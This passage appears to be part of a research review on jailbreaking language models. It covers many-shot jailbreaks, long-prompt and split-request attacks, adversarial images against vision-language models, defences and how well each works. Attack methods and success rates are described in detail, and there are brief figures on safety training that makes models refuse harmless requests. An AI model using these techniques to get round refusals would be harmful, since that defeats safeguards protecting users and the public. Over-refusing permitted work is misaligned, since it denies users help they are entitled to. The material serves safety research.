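The team ran the attack on five models from the Claude 2.0 family that had all gone through reinforcement learning but differed in their number of parameters. The larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster from the demonstrations and needed fewer of them to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anthropic found this worrying because larger models could also do the most damage. The result resembles what Wei and colleagues saw with encoded requests, where the more capable model was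 easier to jailbreak because it understood more.

The effect of size was not the same on every task. The team also tested an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two ordinary benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For these it could describe all the sizes with one formula,

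negative log-likelihood = *C*_n(1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−*α*_n) + *C*_N(1 + *N*/*N*_c)^(−*α*_N),

where *N* is the number of parameters. The first term is the bounded power law again, and nothing in it depends on *N*. Larger models did better at every number of examples, but they did not learn faster from each one. The formula failed on the personality questions. So a larger exponent in larger models is something the team saw on some tasks, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a general law of language models.

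Size may also affect how much training it takes to suppress a behaviour. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned small models on one of several artificial languages, the larger ones needed more fine-tuning before the starting weight shifted towards that language. Their largest model had 114 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial assistant. Neither result can be used to predict how vulnerable a current model will be, because developers have changed their training methods as well as model size.

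Harmless tasks produced the same kind of curve. The team gave the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia questions, logic puzzles and tests of common sense. For each dataset, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer followed a power law in the number of examples. Anthropic took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning use related mechanisms.

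The inference is plausible, but the curves alone give it limited support, because different processes can produce power laws. If it is correct, a repair may reduce the model's ability to learn from useful examples. That would be a real loss, because Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that going from a few examples to hundreds or thousands significantly improved performance on a wide variety of ordinary tasks.

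Anthropic also worked out a simplified mathematical model that produces a power law. In this model, the network condenses each demonstration into a vector and uses the average of the *n* vectors to answer the final question. Because demonstrations vary randomly, the average differs from its long-run value by an error proportional to 1/√*n*. This error averages out to zero, so to first order it does not change the expected success rate. The second-order term depends on the square of the error, which does not average out to zero and is proportional to 1/*n*, giving the power law.

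The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. Averaging alone can thus produce a power law, but this does not explain why the exponent was larger in larger models. The team left it to others to check whether real models work this way.

### What further training changed

The team used the law to test whether refusal training makes a model less responsive to demonstrations or only gives it a safer starting point. It first fitted the curve at successive stages of ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, but neither reduced the exponent. In the worked example, this corresponds to doubling *C*. The model became safer on short prompts, but each further batch of demonstrations was as effective as before.

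Reinforcement learning tends to make a model more certain of its preferred answers, which makes every other answer less likely, whether or not the model has learned anything about harm. To check whether this explained the higher intercept, the team recalculated the probabilities after artificially making the model less certain. This lowered the intercept a little, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so greater certainty could not have been the main reason for the rise.

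The team then trained the model against the attack itself. They built a fine-tuning dataset of prompts with up to ten demonstrations, each prompt paired with a harmless response for the model to imitate. The demonstration questions, their answers, and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which gave eight combinations. The team wanted the model to behave well regardless of what came earlier in the prompt, without losing its ability to handle long inputs.

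After up to a billion tokens of this training, the team tested the model on prompts with up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept had risen again, and the exponent had hardly changed. The model still learned from harmful demonstrations, but harmless ones no longer made harmless answers more likely, apparently because the model already gave such answers as readily without examples.

Reinforcement learning aimed at the attack also raised the intercept without changing the exponent. The team took a smaller model and replaced the usual harmful prompts in its training with prompts containing up to ten demonstrations. A separate scoring model penalised harmful responses. The result was the same even when these prompts made up half of the training mix. The team also saw no significant change in *K*, the floor, in any of these experiments. A higher floor would have been another way to limit the attack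 on prompts of any length.

These results fit the Bayesian account, in which training changes the starting odds but not the evidence each demonstration provides. The team added prompts of this kind to the training, but the curve did not become flatter. This counts against the idea that refusals failed only because the training had lacked such prompts.

But ten demonstrations are far fewer than the 205 or 256 in the attack. A model that has never had to refuse after a hundred harmful answers may need training on prompts that long, which the team did not try. The paper acknowledges that a different kind of fine-tuning might work better, and Ackerman and Panickssery later reported that training on longer runs of demonstrations flattened the slope in a small Llama model.

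The claim that the exponent stayed the same is also less precise than it sounds. The paper has no error bars, which the team defended by saying it was describing trends rather than precise numbers. That is reasonable for most purposes, but small changes in an exponent have large effects. In the worked example, reducing *α* from 0.5 to 0.45 would raise the number of demonstrations needed for even odds from 133 to about 229. That reduction in *α* could be hard to see on a plot without error bars. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis either, because the company did not release most of the models, data and code.

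Raising the intercept may still be worth a great deal. Solving the formula for the number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds gives

*n* = (*C*/0.693)^(1/*α*),

so doubling *C* multiplies that number by 2^(1/*α*). This is a factor of 4 when *α* is 0.5, but 1,024 when *α* is 0.1. For a model that learns slowly from demonstrations, a higher intercept could push the dangerous prompt length beyond the end of the context window. Anthropic conceded that this might be good enough for products with a limited window.

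Its main reservation was that other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again, making shorter prompts effective. Longer windows also undo the gain in practice, since they let an attacker add the missing demonstrations. A developer who relies on the intercept therefore has to repeat the calculation whenever the window grows or someone discovers a new jailbreak.

### Defences added to the prompt

A developer could stop many-shot jailbreaking altogether by shortening the context window, but Anthropic did not want to take long inputs away from its customers. It instead compared two ways of changing prompts before they reached the model, using the same 205-demonstration attack.

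The first defense placed 20 examples of refusals before the user's prompt, which reduced the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. Under the Bayesian argument, the refusals were evidence for an assistant that declines, but the demonstrations of compliance outnumbered them ten to one. A developer could add more refusals but would have to keep adding them as attackers wrote longer prompts, which the team considered impractical.

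The second defence put a written warning before and after the user's prompt, saying that the question might be an attempt to trick the model and that the model was free to refuse. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%, which is about the judge's error rate on human-labelled responses. The warning also kept success low on shorter attacks, down to eight demonstrations. A few sentences did what a billion tokens of fine-tuning had not, although the team judged the warning by success rates and the fine-tuning by the slope of the curve. The team did not publish a fitted exponent for prompts with the warning, so these results don't show whether the defence would hold at several thousand demonstrations.

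The paper's main text says the requests the team used concerned deception, but an appendix says the team chose 256 questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, since the starting rate of 61% is close to the four-category average of 59% at 205 demonstrations and well below the 73% for deception.

The more serious gap is that the team did not measure how the warning would affect ordinary users. A model that receives a warning with every prompt might refuse harmless questions, or make less use of the examples a user supplies for a legitimate task. The test requests were all harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The study also reports no trial in which an attacker knew about the warning and tried to evade it. In April 2024 Anthropic said it already had some protections on its systems and was still examining how such defences affected the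 usefulness of its models, including the new Claude 3 family.

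## Experiments on prompt length itself and on harmful aims spread through a long text

When Anthropic added demonstrations to a prompt, it also made the prompt longer, so its results can't show which change weakened refusals more. If the demonstrations are responsible, developers can train against long runs of harmful exchanges or screen for them. But if length alone is enough, any long document could make a model less safe, including ordinary contracts and reports that a filter would not flag.

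Later researchers separated the effects of a prompt's length and content by keeping the length fixed and changing the text, or by keeping the request fixed and adding text around it. Refusals became rarer in some models, became more common in others, and stayed the same in a few.

### Replacing the demonstrations with filler

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) mainly tested six open models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt had an opening instruction, filler and one of 50 harmful requests, chosen because Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o refused them when asked plainly. The longest prompts had 128,000 tokens, almost twice as many as Anthropic's longest.

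Some of the filler was the usual kind, exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The rest was harmless: ordinary questions with their answers, essays by the investor Paul Graham, and Lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin-like text that designers use as a placeholder. These are the attack success rates with no filler and with about 128,000 tokens of each kind:

| Model | No filler | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Essays | Meaningless prose |
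|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 87% | 71% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 14% | 4% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 85% | 33% | 15% | 95% |

Kim and colleagues concluded that length was the main factor and that the content of the examples mattered little, but the table doesn't support this as a general rule. Meaningless prose did raise the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 95%. But in four of the six models, none of the long prompts raised success by more than a few points, and in one of these, Qwen 2.5 14B, all of them lowered it. Content mattered a great deal in the other two models. Meaningless prose was the least effective filler against Qwen 2.5 7B and the most effective against Llama 3.1 70B.

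Repeating a single exchange until it filled the prompt produced a similar difference between models. Attacks succeeded around 80% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, whether the exchange was harmful or harmless, but less than 10% of the time against Qwen 2.5 7B. Length alone was therefore not enough to weaken Qwen's refusals, which failed only when the long text was varied and made sense.

The best evidence for length comes from a test that changed the number of demonstrations while keeping the prompt at 128,000 tokens. The prompt held 128 long exchanges, 512 medium ones or about 2,000 short ones. Success against Llama 3.1 70B was 88%, 85% and 80%, so sixteen times as many demonstrations made no real difference. But success was still 68% with only 128 of the short exchanges, which made a far shorter prompt, and it was 4% with 128 of the medium ones. Neither length nor the number of demonstrations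 explains that pattern.

### The instruction at the start of the prompt

A more basic problem is that every prompt in the table opened with an instruction written to elicit compliance, which is itself a jailbreak. That instruction is why Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 36% of the requests before the team added any filler. The experiment therefore measured how filler changes the instruction's effect, which is a narrower question than whether long text weakens refusals.

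The team also ran the attack with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, but only with harmful exchanges as filler. In all six models, success stayed at or below 6% with up to 128 exchanges, or about 32,000 tokens. With 256 exchanges, the highest rate was 10%. Success jumped only with 512 exchanges, at the very end of the context window, reaching 92% in Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% in Llama 3.1 70B and 22% in Qwen 2.5 14B. The other three models stayed below 5%. This looks quite different from Claude 2.0, whose refusals weakened steadily from about 16 demonstrations onwards. No run combined the ordinary instruction with harmless filler, so the study doesn't show whether a long harmless document makes a plain harmful request more likely to succeed.

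The jump at the end of the window also calls for some caution. Kim and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o, to decide mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a confused answer that neither refuses nor helps might count as a success. The judge was 96% accurate on 500 question-and-answer pairs from existing datasets, but answers to prompts of 128,000 tokens may be stranger than the answers in those datasets. The team also did not test the models on harmless tasks at these lengths, which would have shown whether they could still do anything properly.

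At middle lengths, harmless text sometimes worked far better than harmful text. With about 8,000 tokens of filler after the eliciting instruction, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 91% of the time with essays, 45% with harmless exchanges and 2% with harmful exchanges. A likely reason is that harmful exchanges help the model recognize what kind of conversation it is in. Before instruction tuning, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful exchanges than to harmless ones, but after tuning it resisted the harmful ones better and the harmless ones worse. This may be an effect of Meta's training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, which the paper notes. If the training taught the model to resist one kind of long prompt, it could still leave other kinds uncovered.

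The effect of meaningless prose is also hard to explain with the Bayesian argument. Harmless exchanges show an assistant answering every question, which is weak evidence for the character who complies, but lorem ipsum contains no assistant and so can't supply evidence about how one behaves. A coverage gap or a general failure on long inputs better explains any effect it has on Llama 3.1 70B.

In a side result, the team found that the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily as demonstrations were added, much as in Anthropic's power law, while the success rate stayed close to zero. Harmful answers can therefore become more likely without a noticeable rise in the success rate.

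### Ordinary tasks on long documents

*LongSafety*, a benchmark that Lu, Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to normal use than Kim's prompts, which are unlike anything a normal user would write. (It is unrelated to the 2024 dataset of the same name.) Annotators collected web documents on subjects such as fraud, suicide and racial bias. For each one, they wrote a request that a model should handle carefully, such as summarizing methods that a criminal could use. The 1,543 documents average 5,424 words, and the prompts contain no demonstrations or jailbreak instructions.

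The researchers gave each request to 16 models, with and without its document. All 16 gave fewer safe answers with the document. The share of safe answers fell from 90% to 78% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 74% to 40% for GPT-4o, and from 74% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B had the second-best score among the open models on short requests and the second-worst on long ones, so a test with only short prompts would have made it look much safer than it was on long ones.

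Part of the decline comes from the scoring. The researchers put the request before the document in one run and after it in another, and a model got credit only if both answers were safe. The short version needed only one safe answer. If a model were safe 90% of the time and its two answers were independent, it would be safe both times in 81% of cases, even if the document had no effect. That would account for most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's decline but not Llama 3.1 8B's, since 74% would become 55% and the measured figure was 13%. The two answers are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real effect of the scoring is probably smaller.

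Two smaller experiments separated the effect of content from that of length. In one, the team paired each of 400 requests with its own relevant document, a document on a different safety issue, or random words, all of the same length. All four models tested were least safe with the relevant document. Random words and unrelated documents had roughly equal effects.

In the other experiment, the team shortened 200 long documents to various lengths, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with only 500 words of relevant text, then hardly changed as the text got longer. The Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew. For the OpenAI models, a tendency to work with a document they are given seems to explain the drop in safety better than the document's length does.

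*LongSafety*, the paper that introduced the older dataset, reports that combining short safety examples with general training on long texts did not make a model safe on long texts. The model needed long safety examples, which also improved its safety on short prompts. We would expect this if refusals fail on long documents because safety training left such documents out.

### Agents that lose the ability to act

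A model that has lost track of a long prompt may stop refusing because it no longer does anything coherent. To distinguish this from a loss of safety, researchers have to test harmless tasks alongside harmful ones. Hadeliya and colleagues did this with agents, adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm, a set of multi-step tasks with imitation tools for searching the web, sending emails and posting on social media. For most runs, they chose the easiest version of the tasks, which names the first tool to use and spells out the steps.

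With more random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused more harmful tasks, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused fewer. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in the experiment. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate was fairly steady until the model neared the limit of its context window, then jumped.

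It is unclear how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. The abstract gives the rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the results section reports that it halved, which would put it at about 40%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the direction of the change is safer to cite than its size.

For the amount of harm done, the discrepancy turns out to matter little. Suppose an agent refuses a share *r* of harmful tasks and handles the rest as competently as harmless ones, on which it scores *c*. Its score on harmful tasks should then be about

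(1 − *r*) × *c*.

GPT-4.1-nano scored about 80% on harmless tasks without padding and 40% with 200,000 tokens. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 before and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 after, which matches the threefold fall the researchers measured. So the rise in refusals and the loss of ability together explain the result well. Grok 4 Fast scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so it had no ability left to carry out harmful ones, whether it refused 10% or 40% of them.

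This means that a refusal rate alone is weak evidence about safety in very long prompts. Grok 4 Fast also refused some harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its abilities had deteriorated further. The fall in refusals could still be harmful, because a future model might keep its abilities at such lengths and still refuse less.

The position of the padding also mattered, as both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task description than after it. Two prompts of the same length can therefore be very different tests, depending on how far back the instructions are.

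The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers reached three of the four models through an intermediary service, whose own filters may have produced some of the refusals. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-5 on harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens, so we can't tell whether it kept its abilities as well as its refusals beyond that length.

### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

All of these experiments put the harmful request in one place. A harmful aim can also be spread through a long text so that no single passage states it, and a model that is good at working with long documents may infer it. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would then refuse in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*

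The team took 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and prepared four versions of each. One contained the full request. The other three split the aim into two, three or four incomplete parts, and the four-part version also left the model to infer an unstated connection. The team hid the text at random places in books and ended every prompt with the same neutral question. They tested prompts with no added text, with 16,000 tokens and with 64,000 tokens.

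A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the team counted everything below 5 as safe. The safe share is thus not quite a refusal rate, because an answer that leaves out a step, or misses one of the hidden parts, also counts as safe. These are the averages for 15 models:

| Form of the harmful aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
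| Two parts | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three parts | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four parts and an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Long text had only a small effect on requests stated in full. Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%, accounts for about half of that effect. The other fourteen models still averaged 97% at 64,000 tokens.

Most of the drop in safe responses to divided requests came from dividing the aim, not from prompt length. Splitting the aim in two lowered the safe share by 40 points when the prompt contained only the two parts and the question. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 15. Stated requests lost 5 points over the same range, so the gap between stated and inferred aims grew by 10 points, from 40 to 50, with all of that growth occurring by 16,000 tokens. The results mainly show a gap in recognising inferred aims, which long text makes somewhat worse, although the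 paper presents them as a safety gap in long contexts.

The averages also conceal a very wide spread. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Stated in full, 64,000 tokens | Two parts, no added text | Two parts, 16,000 tokens | Two parts, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (thinking) | 100% | 57% | 67% | 69% |
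| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 84% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 67% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 40% | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 33% | 3% | 2% |

Length had a large effect on GPT-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had little or no effect on GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With 100 requests, their small changes between no added text and 64,000 tokens could be chance. Qwen3-Next became safer, perhaps because it sometimes missed one of the parts, though the study doesn't establish that. A developer's reputation doesn't predict how a model will do, since Claude Haiku 4.5 held up better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

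Fu and colleagues checked whether models failed to understand what the parts added up to. They split harmless aims in the same way, and GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of them at every length. When harmful aims were spread through 64,000 tokens of text, it responded safely in only 40% to 53% of cases. The model could evidently reconstruct the aims, so the failure was in how it responded to them. This is a kind of mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues did not test, in which the model can infer an aim from scattered hints but refuses much more reliably when the aim is written out.

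The researchers allowed the parts to contain specific technical details, so a model that failed the test was often assembling information that the prompt had supplied. Such an answer is less dangerous than one that provides missing knowledge, because the user already has all the pieces. In 54% of the divided requests, at least one part gave some hint of harm, according to a second judge model, and the tested models frequently overlooked it.

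More safety training made the model safer when it had to infer a harmful aim, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. The team tested two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had trained further for safety. Both were safe on every request stated in full. When they had to infer the harmful aim, they were safe in 82% and 55% of cases, up from 34% for the original model. They also refused 41% and 36% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

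### Whether more reasoning helps

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some let the user choose how much of this reasoning to do. Fu and colleagues varied the setting in GPT-oss-120b. These are the safe shares on inferred aims, averaged over the three ways of splitting them:

| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
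| High | 92% | 63% |

The improvement at 64,000 tokens is large, though the model still fulfilled more than a third of the harmful aims at the highest setting. The low-effort figures may be unreliable, because the paper also gives their average across all three lengths as 27%, which is impossible if two of the three are 72% and 12%.

The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests why effort matters. With 16,000 tokens of text, the model put the parts together without recognising the aim as harmful in 73% of cases at low effort and 13% at high effort. Cases in which it noted the danger but complied anyway fell less, from 20% to 10%. The researchers called this only an observation. A model's written reasoning may not show everything that determines its answer.

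OpenAI had found a similar benefit in its own models a year earlier. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer without training them against any of the attacks. The success rate of many kinds of attack fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, with important exceptions.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning does more for models that are already robust, and hypothesizes that it helps more the closer an attack's components are to the model's training data. Fu's figures are compatible with this when compared by the share of unsafe answers removed. Raising reasoning effort from low to high cut unsafe answers from 28% to 8% with no added text, a reduction of about 70%, and from 88% to 37% at 64,000 tokens, a reduction of about 60%. This comparison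 covers only one model and depends on the doubtful low-effort figures. But if the hypothesis is right, reasoning helps a model apply what its training covered and won't make up for training that left out long prompts.

### Why the studies disagree

The clearest comparison is between two tests of GPT-4o mini. In Fu's experiment, it remained safe on 97% of stated requests inside 64,000 tokens of unrelated books. In the *LongSafety* benchmark, a few thousand words of relevant text lowered its share of safe responses from 64% to 37%. The tests used different requests and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the shorter text reduced safety much more, so length can't be the reason. A document about fraud, unlike a novel, makes a request about fraud look like ordinary work on a document.

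Kim's results and Fu's conflict less than they seem to. Fu's longest prompts had 64,000 tokens, and at about that length Kim's models also complied with no more than 10% of the requests when given an ordinary instruction. The large failures came at 128,000 tokens, the end of those models' context windows, or after an instruction that was itself a jailbreak. Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents' abilities often broke down at around 100,000 tokens, so some of the change in refusals at such lengths is probably part of a wider failure to process the text.

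The studies also disagree partly because they tested different generations of models. Anthropic tested Claude 2.0 when long context windows were new and developers had not yet trained against many-shot jailbreaking. By the time of Kim's study, Meta had done so, and harmful demonstrations had become less effective than harmless essays against some of its models, at least at middle lengths. The newest models in Fu's study date from late 2025. All of these except Gemini 3 Flash handled a plainly stated request safely more than 90% of the time, even in a long text. They might still fail with hundreds of demonstrations, which that study did not include.

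On this evidence, neither demonstrations nor length is the general cause. When the instruction is ordinary and the added text is unrelated, length alone has had little effect on most models' refusals up to about 64,000 tokens. Length has more effect when something else already makes the model more likely to comply, such as relevant material, a jailbreak instruction or an aim that the model has to infer. These findings cover only single prompts and short agent tasks. In a long conversation, the model writes much of the text itself, and its own earlier answers may affect it differently from a pasted book.

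An experiment would settle more of the dispute if it put a plain harmful request after an ordinary instruction and harmless filler, extended the prompts past 100,000 tokens, and gave the same models harmless tasks at every length. Kim's study did not combine an ordinary instruction with harmless filler, Fu's stopped at 64,000 tokens, and Hadeliya's tested only four models, one of which could no longer do the harmless tasks.

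## Experiments with images altered pixel by pixel

Researchers who have a model's weights have found adversarial images much more reliable than long prompts. In the main studies, they found a picture that worked against every open vision-language model they attacked. Researchers disagree about whether such a picture also works on models whose weights are secret, as they are for most commercial assistants.

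### From wrong labels to harmful answers

Adversarial images come from research on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "bus". In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that they could make a classifier give a photograph whatever label they chose by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. They found these changes by calculating how each pixel affected the classifier's output. Pictures made to fool one classifier often fooled others.

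Anyone with a vision-language model's weights can use the same calculation to search for a picture that makes a harmful answer more likely, even though the model has no list of labels.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, searched for texts and images that would make a model misbehave. They mostly wanted to know how badly a model can behave in the worst case, whether or not anyone would actually attack it. Engineers might similarly test a self-driving car under the worst possible conditions without expecting anyone to try to make it crash.

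The team began with text, running two existing automated search methods against Vicuna, an open chat model. The better method succeeded at most 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the methods were poor, the team used an older model, GPT-2, to build test cases that were known to be solvable, because trying huge numbers of texts had already turned up one that worked. The better method solved only 11% of these cases, so its low success rate against Vicuna was little evidence that Vicuna was robust.

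The image search succeeded every time on all four systems the team attacked. These were small open models that connected a vision encoder to Vicuna or a similar language model. Success only meant that the answer contained a toxic word or phrase the team had picked beforehand. Under the same kind of check, a text attack had counted as successful when Vicuna swore at the user and then explained that it was joking. In one of the longer examples, a model gave advice on getting away with murder, which Carlini and colleagues described as rather poor, probably because the model wasn't capable of better. The 100% success rate is therefore evidence that the attack can control a few words, but much weaker evidence that the models would give useful help with a dangerous task.

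The systems also differed in how much the team had to change the picture. The paper calls LLaVA, one of the systems, ten times more vulnerable than the others, but by its own averages the others needed changes only about three to five times as large.

### One picture for many requests

A picture that produces one chosen phrase is a limited threat, since an attacker would need a new picture for each request. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that a single picture could weaken refusals much more generally. They had posted the study as a preprint in 2023, shortly before Carlini's team published its own.

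They collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, and searched for a picture that made a model more likely to produce them. They then showed the picture to the model together with 40 harmful instructions, many of which had nothing to do with the sentences. The main target was MiniGPT-4, a small open model built on Vicuna. It answered each instruction ten times, and the researchers read the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers that they judged harmful:

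| Added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture of a panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Slightly altered panda | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Picture with no limit on changes | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Text found by automated search | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The results in the second and third columns are the most surprising, because the 66 sentences contained neither disinformation nor instructions for crimes. The picture evidently did more than make the model repeat one kind of insult. For example, when asked how to get away with murdering a spouse, MiniGPT-4 refused in 70% of attempts with the ordinary picture and complied in 78% of attempts with the altered one.

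The table also shows that MiniGPT-4's refusals were weak even with an ordinary picture, when it gave harmful answers to half of the requests about violence and crime. The last column is less reliable than the others because, judging by its percentages, it covered only three instructions.

LLaVA is a better test of strong refusals because the version in this study was built on Llama 2's chat model, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning to decline harmful requests. The team gave it 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations and scored the results with an automatic classifier. LLaVA produced toxic text 9.2% of the time without an attack and 52.3% of the time with an image made to attack it. Stronger refusal training had therefore greatly reduced toxic text on ordinary inputs but had not made the model robust to this attack. The test measured toxic continuations, which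 are not the same as harmful instructions.

Searching for text took about twelve times as much computation as searching for a picture and worked less well. On violence and crime, the text it found made harmful answers less common. Qi and colleagues were careful not to conclude that attacking through images will always be easier, since better text searches might narrow the gap. Another team published a much stronger text search the same year.

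### What these results say about refusal training

Both studies show that refusal was not robust in the worst case. A model may refuse nearly every harmful request that people normally send it and still comply when given certain inputs, which a search guided by its weights can find. A high average refusal rate doesn't rule out such inputs.

MiniGPT-4's developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they connected the vision encoder, so without an image in the prompt, the model was the same as Vicuna. Its refusal training was intact but had consisted entirely of text. Developers often retrain the language model when they connect a vision encoder, which can accidentally undo some of its safety training, but that can't explain the results for MiniGPT-4.

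These experiments can't show whether the weakness comes from a gap in training coverage or is built into the models, because neither team trained a model on altered images and then searched for new ones that would work against it.

The results also don't show that closed products fail in the same way, since their customers don't have the weights. People who have an open model's weights can usually retrain it to stop refusing altogether, so an adversarial image adds little. Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI cited their work and confirmed similar threats in private tests of GPT-4's image feature. But OpenAI has GPT-4's weights, so its tests don't show what an outsider could do.

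An outsider would have to make the image on an open model and hope that it transferred, meaning that it also worked on the closed one. This was reasonable to expect, since altered images often transfer between image classifiers, and the stronger text search of 2023 produced strings on open models that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

Qi's team found some transfer among its three open models. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% in InstructBLIP, which also used Vicuna, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% in LLaVA. These figures probably overstate how well a typical image transfers, because the team reported the strongest of several images for each pair of models. They also measure toxicity, so they don't show that the second model became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

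### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open models, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). Most of the models came from a collection called Prismatic, whose models differ in known ways, such as their vision encoder, language model or training data, so the team could check which similarities between two models helped an image transfer.

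The researchers searched for images that made harmful answers to a set of requests more likely, then tested the images with requests not used in the search. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how helpful the answers were. The images always worked on the attacked model and were effective across many kinds of request. This confirms Qi's main finding on far more models.

The images had little or no effect on models other than the ones they were made for. This was true whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had been through safety training. The team also made single images for eight models at once, using three different groups of eight. Each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

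The images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the harmfulness scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. In another test, the team made an image for a model that had gone through its training data once. After the developers' training had continued to three passes through the data, the image raised the model's score only from about 30% to 40%. Even a small change in how the developers trained the connection between the vision encoder and the language model prevented transfer entirely.

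In the one strong success, an image the team made by attacking eight near-copies of the target model worked almost as well on the target as any image could. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model, though a company that openly releases a close relative of its product might make this easier.

Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable images are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches, and they tested no closed models. Still, a method whose images fail to transfer between two open models with the same vision encoder seems unlikely to work on a commercial model of unknown design.

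### Why the images may fail to transfer

These attacks may fail to transfer to other models partly because there are so many possible pictures. A picture of the size used in the study consists of 786,432 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are roughly 10^1,900,000 such pictures, compared with about 10^100 of the short strings used in the best-known text attack. With so many pictures available, a search can easily find one that exploits quirks of the one or eight models it targets but has no effect on another. This would explain why the team found it no harder to attack eight models at once than to attack one.

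Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a different explanation, which is that each model has its own internal code for pictures. Suppose a model turns an input *x* into a vector *φ*(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *w* is a fixed list of weights. A second model gives exactly the same output for every input, but all its vectors are rotated, and its weights are rotated to match. A change to the input itself must then have the same effect on both models. But if an attacker adds a small vector *δ* directly to the internal vector, the output changes by

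*w* · *δ* in the first model and *w* · (*Qδ*) in the second,

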